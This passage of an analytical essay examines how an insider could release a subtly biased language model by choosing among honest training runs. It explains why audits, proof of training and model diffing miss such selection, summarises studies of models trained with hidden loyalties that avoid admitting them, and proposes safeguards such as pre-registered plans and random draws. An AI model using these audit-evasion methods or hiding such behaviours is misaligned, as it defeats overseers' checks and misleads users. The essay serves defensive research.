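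Colleagues may be a bigger obstacle. Another LessWrong essay, *Secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a company is unlikely to adopt one team's model without broad agreement, because deploying a new model takes so much work. The need for agreement would stop an insider from promoting an obviously inferior candidate, but it offers less protection when the team has already accepted two finalists and needs a reason to prefer one.

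According to the first essay, senior executives and technical leads are best placed to train a loyalty into a model, since they have direct access to the training systems. They have the least need for selection. Selection would suit someone who has a say in the release but can't alter the training, and who would be satisfied with a modest bias in whatever direction is available among the finalists.

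## What an audit can show about how a model was chosen

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new model favours one cloud supplier, and the developer asks an outside auditor to investigate. The auditor has to find out whether the model has the bias and, if so, whether anyone chose the model because of it. Tests of the released model can show the bias, but they reveal little about why the team chose it over the others.

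An auditor can check a developer's account of its training by rerunning the disclosed code on the disclosed data and comparing the result with the released model. This will detect weights that someone edited by hand, but not an insider's choice of one model from several honest runs, because the disclosed data and code did produce the chosen model, and the rejected ones would pass the same check.

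With a large language model, even an honest rerun may match the original only roughly, because training is non-deterministic. Repeating the recipe with new seeds and measuring the bias in each result would be more informative. If 19 new models all favoured the supplier less than the released one, the auditor would know that the release was unusual for its recipe. Few auditors could afford this for pretraining, though some might for fine-tuning. Such a result would still not prove that anyone chose the model for its bias, since one of any 20 honest runs has to be the most extreme.

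### What each level of access reveals

Chou and colleagues describe four levels of access an auditor might have, each adding to the one before. The table shows whether an auditor at each level could tell that someone had manipulated the model.

| What the auditor receives | Someone edited the weights | Someone picked from honest runs |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
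| Also the chance to query the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a plan registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

A developer can pass an audit of its documents by describing either kind of manipulation, editing weights or choosing a checkpoint selectively, in vague but true terms. Querying the model doesn't expose a selective choice either, because the auditor is testing the real model and its outputs are consistent. The auditor can detect edited weights by using the data and code to rebuild the original model. The auditor can check whether the released model came from the search the developer promised only if the developer registered a plan beforehand.

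The table covers detection of manipulation, not of the bias itself, which an auditor with query access may well detect. It also assumes that the developer hands over the code for the released model but does not disclose the rest of the search. If the auditor also received records of every run, they would know the size of the candidate pool even without a registered plan. The records would not establish why the team chose as it did, but the auditor could analyse them.

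Researchers have proposed "proof of training", which lets a developer demonstrate that a model came from a particular training run. Some versions do this without revealing the data, which some developers may be unwilling to share. Chou and colleagues recommend proof of training as a defense against edited weights. It would not expose an insider who selectively chose a model, because that model would also have a valid proof.

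### Looking for the bias

An auditor who can only question a model has to think of the right questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician in certain circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They then tested five questioning techniques, giving auditors varying amounts of information about the loyalty.

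Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about did not detect the loyalty, even when they knew the circumstances in which it appeared. Knowing the politician helped a little. With that knowledge, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of answers from one model, but many other techniques still found nothing. The researchers collected only 30 answers for each combination of model and technique, so even where they found nothing, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

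They also used Petri, the automated auditor that other researchers used to look for hidden preferences for owls and Fanta. Unless Petri was given both the politician and the circumstances, it scored the loyal models much the same as ordinary ones. Even with that information, some ordinary models looked loyal. The smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations with Petri, apparently because it tended to help with extreme requests in general.

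An auditor therefore needs to compare a model's answers about different possible beneficiaries. When the researchers told the auditors everything and substituted other politicians' names, the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyal behaviour in 18 per cent of answers about the real beneficiary and 4 to 8 per cent of answers about four other politicians. An auditor could test a list of possible beneficiaries this way, but the number of tests grows quickly if each beneficiary also has to be tested in many circumstances.

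A bias that arose by chance should in one respect be easier to find than one trained in deliberately, because nobody has trained the model to hide it or to show it only to certain users. An auditor who thinks to test the model on cloud computing can ask it a few hundred questions and compare how its answers treat the suppliers. But the bias may be slight, and most auditors will have no reason to test that subject.

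Checking the training data worked better against the planted loyalty. The researchers had a language model read 100 conversations chosen at random from it and rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations given the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 per cent, one of the three given that rating was. In a forum post about the work, the researchers argue that a poisoned conversation in fine-tuning data has no innocent explanation, and that finding one should be enough to start a full investigation.

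Selecting a biased model from several candidates leaves no poisoned training example for an audit to find. The data would have been the same if the team had released another candidate from the same recipe, so a better data monitor would not help. Data checks are also less reliable against sophisticated poisoning than these results suggest because, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, training examples that look harmless can pass on behavioural traits.

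#### Automated investigators

Language models can now conduct much of an audit themselves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. The behaviours included constant flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator audited every version 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each audit.

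The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another language model write many different opening passages for the model under investigation to continue. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

The right tool sometimes made a great difference. The investigator found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 audits by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the text-continuation tool. Other tools distracted the investigator. When it could read summaries of conversations Petri had already held, it spent less time questioning the model itself, and its success rate fell to 30.9 per cent.

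These results complicate Banerjee and Aarne's view that evaluators can easily detect systematic ideological bias. The investigator reliably detected behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It had more trouble with behaviours that appeared only when a conversation reached a particular subject, as a preference for one cloud supplier would.

Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave concentrated traces, whereas a trait that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. They also did not remove the original model's own quirks, so an investigator could report a real problem that nobody had planted. Auditors of a released model face the same difficulty, since any checkpoint will have some odd preferences and finding one does not show that anybody intended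 it.

#### Comparing two checkpoints

If the developer has kept a rejected finalist, the auditor can compare it with the released model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to do this using only the models' answers. The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions to find recurring differences. The researchers checked the results on another 500 prompts.

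This method found differences that Google had not documented between two versions of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version used tables in 0.7 per cent of its answers and the preview version in 13.9 per cent. The preview also used mathematical notation about twice as often. The method's main attraction is that auditors don't have to suspect a particular difference beforehand to find it.

The comparison failed on a model that researchers in an earlier study had trained to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts, so the comparison could not detect it. Even a model trained to give risky financial advice differed in that way on only 3.4 per cent of the prompts, because most of them were about something else. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such comparisons can supplement a safety audit but have not been tested enough to replace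 one.

The same problem would arise with the cloud supplier. An auditor would need about 260 relevant questions for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between recommendation rates of 50 and 62 per cent. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 is about which supplier to use, the auditor would have to collect answers to about 260,000 prompts. An auditor who already suspects a bias involving the supplier can write the 260 questions instead.

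Auditors with access to the weights could also compare the two models' internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to find internal features that one model has and another lacks, again without deciding in advance what to look for. The paper extends this kind of comparison to models with different designs. Two finalists for the same release usually share a design, which should make the comparison simpler. However, a slight difference in how often they recommend a supplier may not correspond to any feature that only one of them has.

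### What a preserved pool can prove

Suppose the auditor has confirmed the bias and the developer has kept all ten candidates. The auditor measures the bias in each and finds that the released model favours the supplier most. If the team's reasons for choosing that model had nothing to do with the supplier, each candidate was equally likely to be the most biased, so this would happen by chance one time in ten.

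One such result is weak evidence. If it happens in three successive releases, each with ten candidates, the probability of getting all three results by chance is (1/10)³, or one in 1,000, which makes chance a much less convincing explanation.

This calculation works only if the auditor had the supplier in mind before examining the candidates. An auditor who examines many traits and then reports the most striking one will nearly always find something. With N candidates and k independent traits, the probability that an innocent choice comes top on at least one trait is

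1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ

With ten candidates and 50 traits, the probability that the released model is the most extreme of the ten on at least one trait is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent. On average, it will be the most extreme on five of the 50. The table gives the probability for other numbers of traits, and the probability of being the most extreme on the same trait three times in a row.

| Traits examined | Top on at least one trait in one release | Top on the same trait in three releases |
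|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 4.9% |

A statistical test is therefore fairly unlikely to expose an insider who does this once. Researchers often require a probability below 5 per cent before they rule out chance, and a single release from a pool of ten cannot meet that standard, even if the released model is the most biased of the ten. The pool would need more than 20 candidates to test one trait named in advance, and nearly 1,000 to test 50 traits examined afterwards. An insider who repeatedly favours the same supplier is much easier to detect.

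An audit can detect repeated biased selection even if the team didn't release the most biased candidate every time. Suppose a team made three releases, each chosen from ten candidates, and the released models ranked first, second and second for bias towards the supplier. Only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations of ranks add up to five or less, so an innocent team would get a total this low just 1 per cent of the time. Again, the auditor must have chosen the supplier and this way of scoring the ranks before looking at the results.

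The same figures show how easily someone could make a false accusation. A competitor with access to the ten candidates could test them for 50 biases, publish only the released model's worst result, and truthfully report that the developer had released the most biased candidate on that measure. A developer's own investigators could make the same false accusation in good faith.

Even when auditors name a trait before testing for it, the result can mislead them if manipulation is rare. If 1,000 teams each have ten candidates and one team secretly picks the candidate that most favours the supplier, about 100 of the other 999 will release their most biased candidate by chance. About 99 per cent of accusations based on this result would then be wrong. If the dishonest team did this in three successive releases, about one innocent team would match its record, and an accusation based on all three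 would be right about half the time. These proportions are only an illustration, because nobody knows how rare manipulation is.

#### When the odds are not one in ten

The calculation also assumes that an honest team is equally likely to release any of the candidates, whatever their bias. Suppose a team always releases the last of ten checkpoints from a single run, and the model's preference for the supplier grows steadily during training. The released model will be the most biased every time, and the figure of one in 1,000 will be meaningless. An auditor should find out how the team usually chooses before calculating any odds.

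A legitimate measure can also be correlated with the trait. If users prefer confident answers, and the model that confidently names one supplier is also the most biased, a team that chooses by user trials will tend to release that model. The statistics can then show that the choice is correlated with the bias, but not that anyone wanted the bias.

People may also disagree about which models belong in the pool. The team might have discarded 30 checkpoints before it drew up a list of ten finalists. If the insider influenced the shortlist, all ten may lean towards the supplier, and an auditor who saw only the finalists might find nothing unusual about the released model. If the developer had deleted all but two models, one chosen without regard to bias would still have an even chance of being the more biased, so the comparison would be almost worthless.

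The problem of multiple tests is less severe than the table suggests when the traits tested are related. A model that favours a supplier in advice to small businesses probably favours it in advice to hospitals too, so adding the second test does little to raise the chance of a false alarm. The tests also have random error, so the insider and the auditor may disagree about which of two similar candidates is more biased if they use different questions.

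### Evidence about what people knew

To show that someone chose a model for its bias, an auditor needs evidence that the person knew about the bias before the decision. Test logs are the most direct source. If they show that a member of the release team privately asked all ten candidates about cloud suppliers, the auditor no longer has to justify singling out this trait from 50. The chance of picking the most biased candidate by accident is then one in ten again, and the auditor can also ask why the person did not share the results.

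The logs alone would not prove bad faith. The person who ran the bias tests might have been looking for the least biased candidate and been outvoted, or might have reported the results to a manager who did nothing. It would be far more incriminating if someone had measured the bias, kept the results private and then argued for the most biased candidate on other grounds.

Messages can help an investigator test whether someone chose a model for the reasons they gave. Suppose the person argued for the model because it did slightly better on a coding test. If the investigator reruns the test and the lead disappears, that is only weak evidence of a pretext, since small leads often disappear on new questions. Stronger evidence would be that the person had dismissed a similar lead in an earlier release, or had first cited a different test and switched when the scores changed. A motive, such as owning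 shares in the supplier, would also matter.

Comparing the released model with the rejected candidates helps to show how much the choice mattered. If the released model recommends the supplier 62 per cent of the time and the other nine recommend it between 60 and 61 per cent, then the recipe produced most of the preference and the insider, if there was one, had almost no effect. If the others range from 44 to 56 per cent, the choice had a large effect. Without the rejected models' weights, an auditor cannot run any tests on them that the team omitted.

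All this depends on records that the insider could not alter or avoid. Banerjee and Aarne's recommendations include tamper-proof logs, strict access controls and programmes to identify insider threats. They focus mainly on tampering with data or weights, but the same logs could show who queried which checkpoint before a decision. Someone who copied the candidates to another machine might leave only a record of the copying, so a lack of logged tests would not prove that nobody had measured the bias.

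Evidence that a model has a trait may not show whether anyone intended it. In July 2025, for example, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said that it was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which cites the case, does not claim that the behaviour was deliberate. Its definition of a secret loyalty requires intent, and the model's answers could not show whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

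There may be no person with a motive. If a coding agent searched through the candidates with little supervision, auditors would learn nothing from messages between employees. They might learn something from the agent's logs, but Chou and colleagues warn that an agent could conceivably disguise its code afterwards, and they cite studies in which auditors had only modest success at spotting sabotaged machine-learning code.

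### What the law makes developers disclose

Chou and colleagues used a language model to search for laws that might require the necessary records, then reviewed the results by hand. Their survey covers 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in ten settings that include insurance, hiring, lending, forensic DNA analysis, bail and scientific publishing. None of the settings requires pre-registration, although some researchers register their studies voluntarily.

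Every setting in the survey requires some documentation, but few guarantee access to anything more. New York City's law on automated hiring tools guarantees access to documents and allows tests of the model in some cases. The European Union's AI Act lets authorities obtain the model and training data for high-risk uses on request. Idaho's rule, one of the strongest, guarantees access to the model and training data for tools that assess defendants before trial. Even in Idaho, an auditor would learn how the chosen model worked but not which other models the developer had tried.

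The court rulings have the same limitation. Five gave someone access to source code, one allowed tests of the model and five provided only documents. Most of the source-code cases concerned software that analyses DNA evidence. Inspecting the code can reveal an error in such software, but it might not reveal that the supplier had built several equally accurate versions and kept the one that prosecutors preferred.

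These rules mostly govern particular uses of a model. New York and California also have laws aimed at the developers of frontier models, but their known requirements do not fill the gap. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, required developers to keep records of specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to National Law Review. Those records would have helped an auditor confirm the released model's scores. But repeating a test has the same weakness as repeating the training, because a model chosen for its bias can have genuine scores.

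The legislature has since repealed and replaced that version, as the bill text from the New York State Senate shows. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It requires a public transparency report before each release. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the main contents as the model's release date, supported languages, types of input and output, and intended uses, along with a way to contact the developer. Large developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments.

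According to Davis Polk, a developer that removes sensitive details from what it publishes must keep the full version for five years. California requires an identical transparency report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. None of these duties covers the candidates a developer rejected. The risk assessments are unlikely to help either, because a modest preference for one cloud supplier would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

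New York could ask for more, because the new law gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking power. Auditors could also look beyond the released model without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026), a proposal with 47 co-authors, sets out four levels of assurance, from audits of limited duration to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. It recommends that auditors have secure access to private information and examine how a company makes its safety decisions. Such an audit could cover the choice of a release candidate if the company had kept the candidates and the records of its discussions.

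## Procedures that limit the choice

An audit can rarely show why a team chose one checkpoint over another, so it makes sense for a developer to limit the choice beforehand. Several procedures do this, though all of them leave an insider some room to favor a biased model.

In an invented example, a team has eight candidates for release. It sets the pass mark one point below the best score, and five candidates pass. The last column shows how often each candidate recommends a particular cloud supplier, which the release tests don't measure.

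| Candidate | Release test score | Passes | Recommends the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 | Yes | 51% |
| 2 | 85.2 | Yes | 47% |
| 3 | 85.0 | Yes | 62% |
| 4 | 84.8 | Yes | 55% |
| 5 | 84.6 | Yes | 50% |
| 6 | 84.1 | No | 44% |
| 7 | 83.9 | No | 58% |
| 8 | 83.2 | No | 49% |

An insider who wants the supplier to do well has privately tested the candidates and knows that candidate 3 is the most biased. The next table compares three ways of choosing.

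| How the team chooses | Chance of releasing candidate 3 | Average supplier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Freely, and the insider persuades the others | 100% | 62% |
| The highest score wins | 0% | 51% |
| Random draw among the five that pass | 20% | 53% |

The ranking rule does best here only because the top scorer happens to be nearly neutral. If candidate 3 had scored 85.5, the rule would have released it with certainty. But if the team settled the details before anyone saw the results, the insider can no longer get candidate 3 released by arguing for it, under either the rule or the draw.

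### Registering the plan

A team can pre-register how it will select a checkpoint. Before the final training runs, it writes down the number of runs, the checkpoints it will save, the tests it will use, the pass mark and the selection rule. Someone outside the team keeps a dated copy.

If there is no plan, the insider can try to change the rule instead of arguing for a candidate. If candidate 3 is the best at coding, the insider can suggest ranking the finalists by their coding scores because so many customers are programmers. Before a random draw, the insider can suggest a stricter pass mark. If the mark is set 0.4 points below the best score, only candidates 1, 2 and 3 pass, and candidate 3's chance of being drawn rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Striking out candidates 2 and 5 for a minor fault such as untidy formatting also raises its chance to 33 per cent, and raises the average supplier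 rate from 53 to 56 per cent.

The plan also has to fix how many times the team runs each test. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and someone tests one of them three times, keeps its best score, and tests the other once. The first candidate will score higher 75% of the time.

Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration but did not test it in an experiment. There are precedents, however. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to register their statistical analyses before a trial. In a 2015 thesis that Chou and colleagues cite, Joshua Kroll proposed that software developers commit to their procedure before any training or evaluation.

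Chou and colleagues also acknowledge that their own recommendation, registering a plan, is easier for an expert doing a single analysis, for example of DNA evidence in a trial, than for companies that keep updating the models in their products. These companies may change even a model's goals in ways they could not have foreseen. The researchers recommend that they keep dated versions, so that a court or regulator can judge a disputed decision by the model that made it. This would stop a lender from searching for a more convenient model after a customer complains, but it would not help with candidate 3, because the insider picked it before the release.

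The objection seems weaker for large updates to a language model, which are separate events with their own tests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have needed five plans. Each update combined many small changes, and the company could hardly have listed them all at the start. But it could have registered a plan after settling on a recipe and before training the final candidates.

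Teams will sometimes have good reasons to depart from a plan, as Droste and colleagues did when they added a stage near the end of training. They should be able to amend the plan if they record the date and the reason. Reviewers should examine an amendment much more closely if it was made after the scores came in.

An insider may also help write the plan. They can push for tests that favor the kind of model they want, or for a plan so loose that almost any choice would comply. If fine-tuning takes little compute, they may already know what models certain seeds produce, so the team should draw the training seeds only after registering everything else.

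### Drawing at random

For the draw to be fair, nobody should be able to predict or control it. One method is to freeze the numbered list of finalists and then ask three people from different departments to each write down a number from 0 to 9,999 and seal it in an envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers and, if there are five finalists, divide the total by five. The remainder is the number of the winning candidate, except that a remainder of 0 means candidate 5. If the numbers are 4,172, 2,086 and 936, the total is 7,194, the remainder is 4 and the team releases candidate 4.

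If even one of the three picks a number at random and keeps it secret, every finalist has an equal chance. Without the envelopes, the last person to choose could pick a number that gave the result they wanted. The team has to freeze the list first because anyone who knew the total could rearrange the candidates to suit it. The team also needs strict rules about repeating a draw, because if the insider can find a pretext to cancel one unwelcome result, candidate 3's chance rises from 20 to 36 per cent.

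A random draw can still release a biased model. In the example this happens one time in five, and that model would harm users just as much as one the insider had picked. But the insider can't count on it. Over three releases with five finalists each, the draw has a 1 in 125 chance of picking the most biased finalist every time. An auditor who later tests the preserved pool can also rely on such odds, because the finalists had equal chances.

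The closest experimental evidence comes from Chou and colleagues' work on tabular data, in which a deliberately chosen model produced the manipulator's result far more often than a randomly chosen one. This supports random selection, but how much it would help with language models is unknown.

The five finalists average 85.0, so the draw loses an average of 0.4 points compared with always releasing the top scorer. The real loss is probably smaller, since small leads often disappear on new questions. A team that finds even this loss too large can set a stricter pass mark in its plan, but it will then draw from a smaller pool.

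### Averaging every finalist

A team can avoid choosing among the five finalists by averaging their weights. If this also averages their traits, the merged model will recommend the supplier about 53 per cent of the time. That equals the long-run average of a random draw, but avoids the draw's one-in-five chance of selecting the finalist that recommends the supplier 62 per cent of the time.

The registered formula must specify which runs go into the average and the weight of each. If the insider persuades the team to leave out candidate 2, the expected rate rises only to 54.5 per cent.

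This safeguard may not reduce quality, since averaging often improves a model, as it did for the larger Olmo 3. But averaging doesn't always work, so the plan needs a fallback, such as choosing a checkpoint at random if the average misses the pass mark.

### Testing for traits without helping the insider

The team could follow all of these rules without learning that candidate 3 favours the supplier. To find out, it would have to run the same broad set of behavioural tests on every finalist, covering companies, political parties, countries and anything else reviewers consider important. A test of the trait itself can rule out the biased candidate directly, while adding general benchmarks only reduces the number of candidates, as the experiments on credit and crime data showed.

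Five finalists form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on 50 topics takes 500 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, the team should expect about 25 false alarms even if the finalists don't differ at all. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely raises the number of questions needed to detect a 12-point difference from about 260 to about 750 per topic. The five finalists would then have to produce nearly 190,000 answers in total, which a large developer could easily manage. Someone still has to choose the topics, and if they leave out cloud computing, the test won't detect candidate 3's bias.

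The trait test results could also help an insider pick a biased model without running private tests. The team can reduce this risk by having different people measure the traits and choose the model. Evaluators test the finalists under code names and exclude any that exceed limits set in the plan. Those who choose see only the release scores and the list of remaining candidates, so an insider among them wouldn't know which finalist to argue for.

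Separation fails if an evaluator passes on the results or if the choosers can question the finalists, so the developer has to restrict access to the models until the decision. A small company may not have enough staff to divide the work. Even a large one will have less information for the choice, because the people who know a product best often learn about a model by using it. Chou and colleagues did not test this safeguard, which rests on the reasoning that nobody can deliberately select for a trait without knowing which candidates have it.

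### Keeping the rejected candidates

If the team keeps all eight candidates and the logs of who tested them, an auditor can later measure how unusual the released one was. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so all eight would fit on one ordinary disk. Security is a bigger concern than storage, because the developer has to protect every extra copy from theft.

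An insider may try to get an inconvenient candidate deleted before anyone counts it. To prevent this, the training system can record a checksum whenever it saves a checkpoint, in a log that the release team can't edit. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. A register of candidates would extend this practice to the choice of model.

Proof of training can support such a register but can't replace it. All eight candidates came from real runs, so each could have a valid proof, and candidate 3's proof would contain nothing about the other seven or why the team preferred it. Chou and colleagues also warn that someone could manipulate the audit by engineering the data, since the developer supplies the data, the run details and the model.

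A registered plan makes the proofs more useful, because an auditor can match the released model to a run on the list. The proofs still can't rule out an unlisted run. An auditor could look for one by comparing the total computing time used with what the listed runs needed. An extra pretraining run would be obvious, but a short fine-tuning run might be too small to notice.

### The case for human judgment

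The GPT-4o update illustrates a serious drawback of strict rules. A rule based only on scores would have excluded the judgment of testers who correctly sensed a problem, and a random draw among finalists could have selected the same model. OpenAI concluded that it should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing, and that its tests would never catch every problem.

A team can still use testers' judgment by letting them veto a candidate but not pick the winner. If the testers dislike one of five candidates, they can exclude it and record why, and the agreed rule then decides among the other four. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised this kind of veto, saying it would block a launch on qualitative evidence if necessary.

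How much influence a veto gives an insider depends on the selection rule and on when the insider uses it. Suppose there are five candidates, numbered by score. If the highest score wins, vetoing candidates 1 and 2 guarantees that the team releases candidate 3. If the team draws at random, the same two vetoes before the draw raise candidate 3's chance only from one in five to one in three. A single veto before the draw raises it from 20 to 25 per cent, but an insider who waits for the draw and vetoes any other winner, forcing a second draw among the remaining four, raises it to 40 per cent. Testers should therefore finish their work before the draw. If someone finds a real danger afterwards, the team has to act on it, but a person with no part in the original choice should confirm the problem.

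It is hard to say how good a reason for a veto must be. If testers had to identify a precise, measurable fault, the GPT-4o testers might not have been able to object, but if a vague impression is enough, an insider can easily invent one. A reasonable compromise is to accept vague reasons but ask a second tester to try the same candidate without hearing the first one's opinion. Two independent impressions that a model is odd are more convincing than one, and an insider would need an accomplice to fake both.

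Vetoes also discard some information. Testers may mildly prefer candidate 5 without finding fault with the others, and a random draw ignores that preference. The team could instead have ten testers score every finalist and give their average a fixed weight in the ranking. An insider among them who scored candidate 3 three points too high would raise its average by only 0.3. This rule uses more of the testers' knowledge but is slightly easier to influence.

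When candidates differ little in quality, the best default seems to be to settle any vetoes first and then average all the finalists, or pick one at random if averaging doesn't work. When testers see large differences, the developer has good reason to use more judgment, and the written reasons for the choice become more important.

### What OpenAI has committed to

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it controls the release of its models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the company divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

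Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can spot its misconduct. Some tests replay records of past work with Codex, the company's coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and publishes results, and outside organisations test its most capable models.

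These reviews determine whether a model may go forward, but all five finalists in the example could pass them, and the team would still have to choose one. The tests could help with that choice. Replaying the same past tasks with every finalist would be a practical way to compare them, and some coding tasks involve choosing a cloud supplier.

日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models during research and nearly all internal and external use afterward. This might record an insider's private questions to the candidate checkpoints. But the monitoring is meant to catch misbehaving models and users who misuse them, and a few hundred questions about cloud suppliers would look harmless.

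OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with the law. The company promises to record why it considers a model's serious risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Access to unreleased weights requires approval from several people and is logged in detail. The framework contains no rule for choosing among several acceptable candidates and no promise to keep the rejected ones.

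Its definition of serious risk also leaves out most of the biases an insider could get by choosing among checkpoints. It covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Harmful manipulation of the public is one of the listed risks, but OpenAI says its approach to it is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A modest preference for one supplier would be hard to find through such monitoring.

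A later switch between near-equivalent checkpoints might attract little attention. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A switch between two checkpoints with equal scores could easily meet that condition, even if the two treat a supplier differently.

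OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisers are also leaders at the company. A similar arrangement for choosing a candidate would need people who had no stake in which one was chosen.

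OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments based on evidence. The structured documents could include a selection plan that lists the checkpoints a run will save and the rule for choosing among them.

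The other initiative is a pilot, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site workplace, discussions with employees and conflicts of interest. Assessors with this access could keep the dated copy of a selection plan and supply one of the sealed numbers for a draw.
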